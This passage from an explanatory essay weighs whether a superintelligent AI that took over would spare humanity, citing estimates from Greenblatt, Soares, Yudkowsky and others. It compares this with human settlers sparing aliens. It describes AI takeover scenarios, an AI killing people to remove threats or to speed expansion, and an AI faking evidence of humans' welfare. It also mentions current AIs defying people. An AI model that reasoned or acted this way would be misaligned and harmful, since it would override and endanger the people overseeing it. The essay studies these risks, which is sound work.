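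Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the comments on his notes. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, care enough to spend at least a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought it 75% likely that trade with others would give AIs a reason to spend that much, if they cared about such trade and nobody paid more for a different outcome. If the two reasons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as his original 85%. Without trade it would be 35%, so his estimates depend more on trade than on kindness.

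Others are more pessimistic. One commenter put the chance that AIs would have any such motive at no more than 10–15%, and the chance of one that came from training at about 1%. In 2026 a critic argued that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. The critic compared this to fatal airliner crashes, which kill everyone on board about half the time and rarely kill an intermediate share. The critic's estimates imply that about 89% of people would die if AIs took over.

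The airliner comparison seems weak because an AI, unlike a crashing plane, can decide when to stop. But the critic also noted that when current AIs defy people, they often seem irrational or openly malicious. An AI like that might not consider how little it would gain by killing everyone.

If many AIs compete, the ones that spend anything on people might also lose ground to those that don't. But a group that gives up only a millionth of its resources falls behind very slowly. Even if AIs replaced themselves every day, the group's numbers relative to its rivals would take about 1,900 years to halve. A bigger danger is that a kind AI would start late, since a rival could use a month's lead to take most of Earth's industry.

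### Someone else might pay

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive for someone who did. It might meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or it might try to bargain with distant civilizations it could never contact, by predicting what they would do. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that an AI might also spare its makers to show other civilizations that it could be trusted, in case it ever met them. It concedes, however, that distant observers could hardly check how people were doing, so the AI might find it easier to kill people and fake the evidence. Soares objects that buyers would have to offer the AI more than it could get by using the resources needed to keep humans alive, and that they could spend their wealth on countless other things. He finds it plausible that an AI would sell aliens stored copies of people's brains, but most people would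 regard that as death. He also thinks humans could not make such a bargain themselves, because they could not tell whether an AI would keep its side. People who expect trade to save humanity are thus mostly relying on the kindness of aliens, or of humans elsewhere who kept control of their AIs.

### How similar are the two cases?

Someone who expects humans to spare aliens but AIs to kill humans may simply be biased in favour of humans, but the two cases do differ.

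One difference is that human kindness has been observed directly. People give far more than a millionth of what they have to others, including distant strangers and animals, although they also destroy a great deal that they claim to value. Nobody has observed an AI with the power to do as it liked with humanity, so anyone judging its kindness has to infer it from how developers train it and from the example of humans. It is reasonable to be less confident in that inference than in the observations of people.

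AIs have a closer connection to humans than human settlers would have to aliens. They learn from human writing, and Christiano thinks there are many ways to care at least a little about the civilization that created you. An AI would also have only one inhabited planet to protect at first, while settlers might have to leave billions of planets alone if life is common.

The timing is worse for humans than for aliens, because the AI would start on Earth. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the AI could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn Earth's matter into probes. Starting somewhere else would take longer, and galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. Settlers would already be rich when they reached most alien planets, and could use the next star instead.

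In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt guessed that leaving Earth intact and growing mostly in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. He guessed that moving people into shelters would delay it by less than a month. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could reach. An AI willing to give people a billionth of its resources could accept that loss, but an AI that cared about them in a different way might not.

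An example from a commenter on the same notes shows why. Suppose an AI values a star that it can use at 1,000 points and loses one point for every person it kills. Killing all eight billion people would then be as bad as losing eight million stars. If there are 10²¹ stars within reach, which is Ord's lower figure, delaying the whole expansion puts eight million of them out of reach in about 20 minutes. The AI would therefore kill everyone rather than wait a month, although the commenter thought it would slow its expansion to keep people alive.

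If the same AI later came to a planet with eight billion aliens, and cared about them as much as it had cared about humans, it would spare them, because it would give up at most one star, worth 1,000 points, to avoid losing eight billion points. So an AI could kill the people who made it and still spare every large civilization it met later. Human settlers with the same preferences would also spare those civilizations.

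Humans would also be more dangerous to an AI than most aliens would be to settlers. A new AI might depend on data centres that people could switch off or bomb, and people could build a second AI to oppose it. Settlers who had crossed interstellar space would be far stronger than a civilization confined to one planet, and microbes could not threaten them. Greenblatt estimates that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, even if expansion killed nobody. Someone could therefore believe that AIs will be exactly as kind as humans and still expect a takeover to kill billions of people.

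Someone can therefore consistently believe that humans would spare aliens but AIs would kill humans. They might think AIs will probably lack the relevant kind of caring, or that AIs will have it but find it harder to act on while taking over. Yudkowsky holds the first view. He thinks kindness resulted from particular accidents of human evolution, so he can trust a nice human with an alien civilization and still expect no kindness from an AI.

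Anyone who says humans will spare aliens because it takes so few resources can't consistently dismiss the same argument about AIs. In both cases, the small sacrifice matters only if the stronger side cares. Someone who argues that slight caring nearly always gets distorted into something as bad as death also can't simply assume that human caring is an exception. Soares is consistent because he doubts that either humans or AIs would leave the weaker side as it is. He expects humans to teach aliens about friendship, and he expects an AI that cared about people to change them as well.

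Christiano is more hopeful in both cases, but his hope that AIs would spare humans depends on the AIs being fairly strong and not fighting one another. Someone could also consistently expect AIs to spare humans and humans to harm aliens, because developers train AIs to be considerate towards people, while people have had no such training regarding alien microbes.
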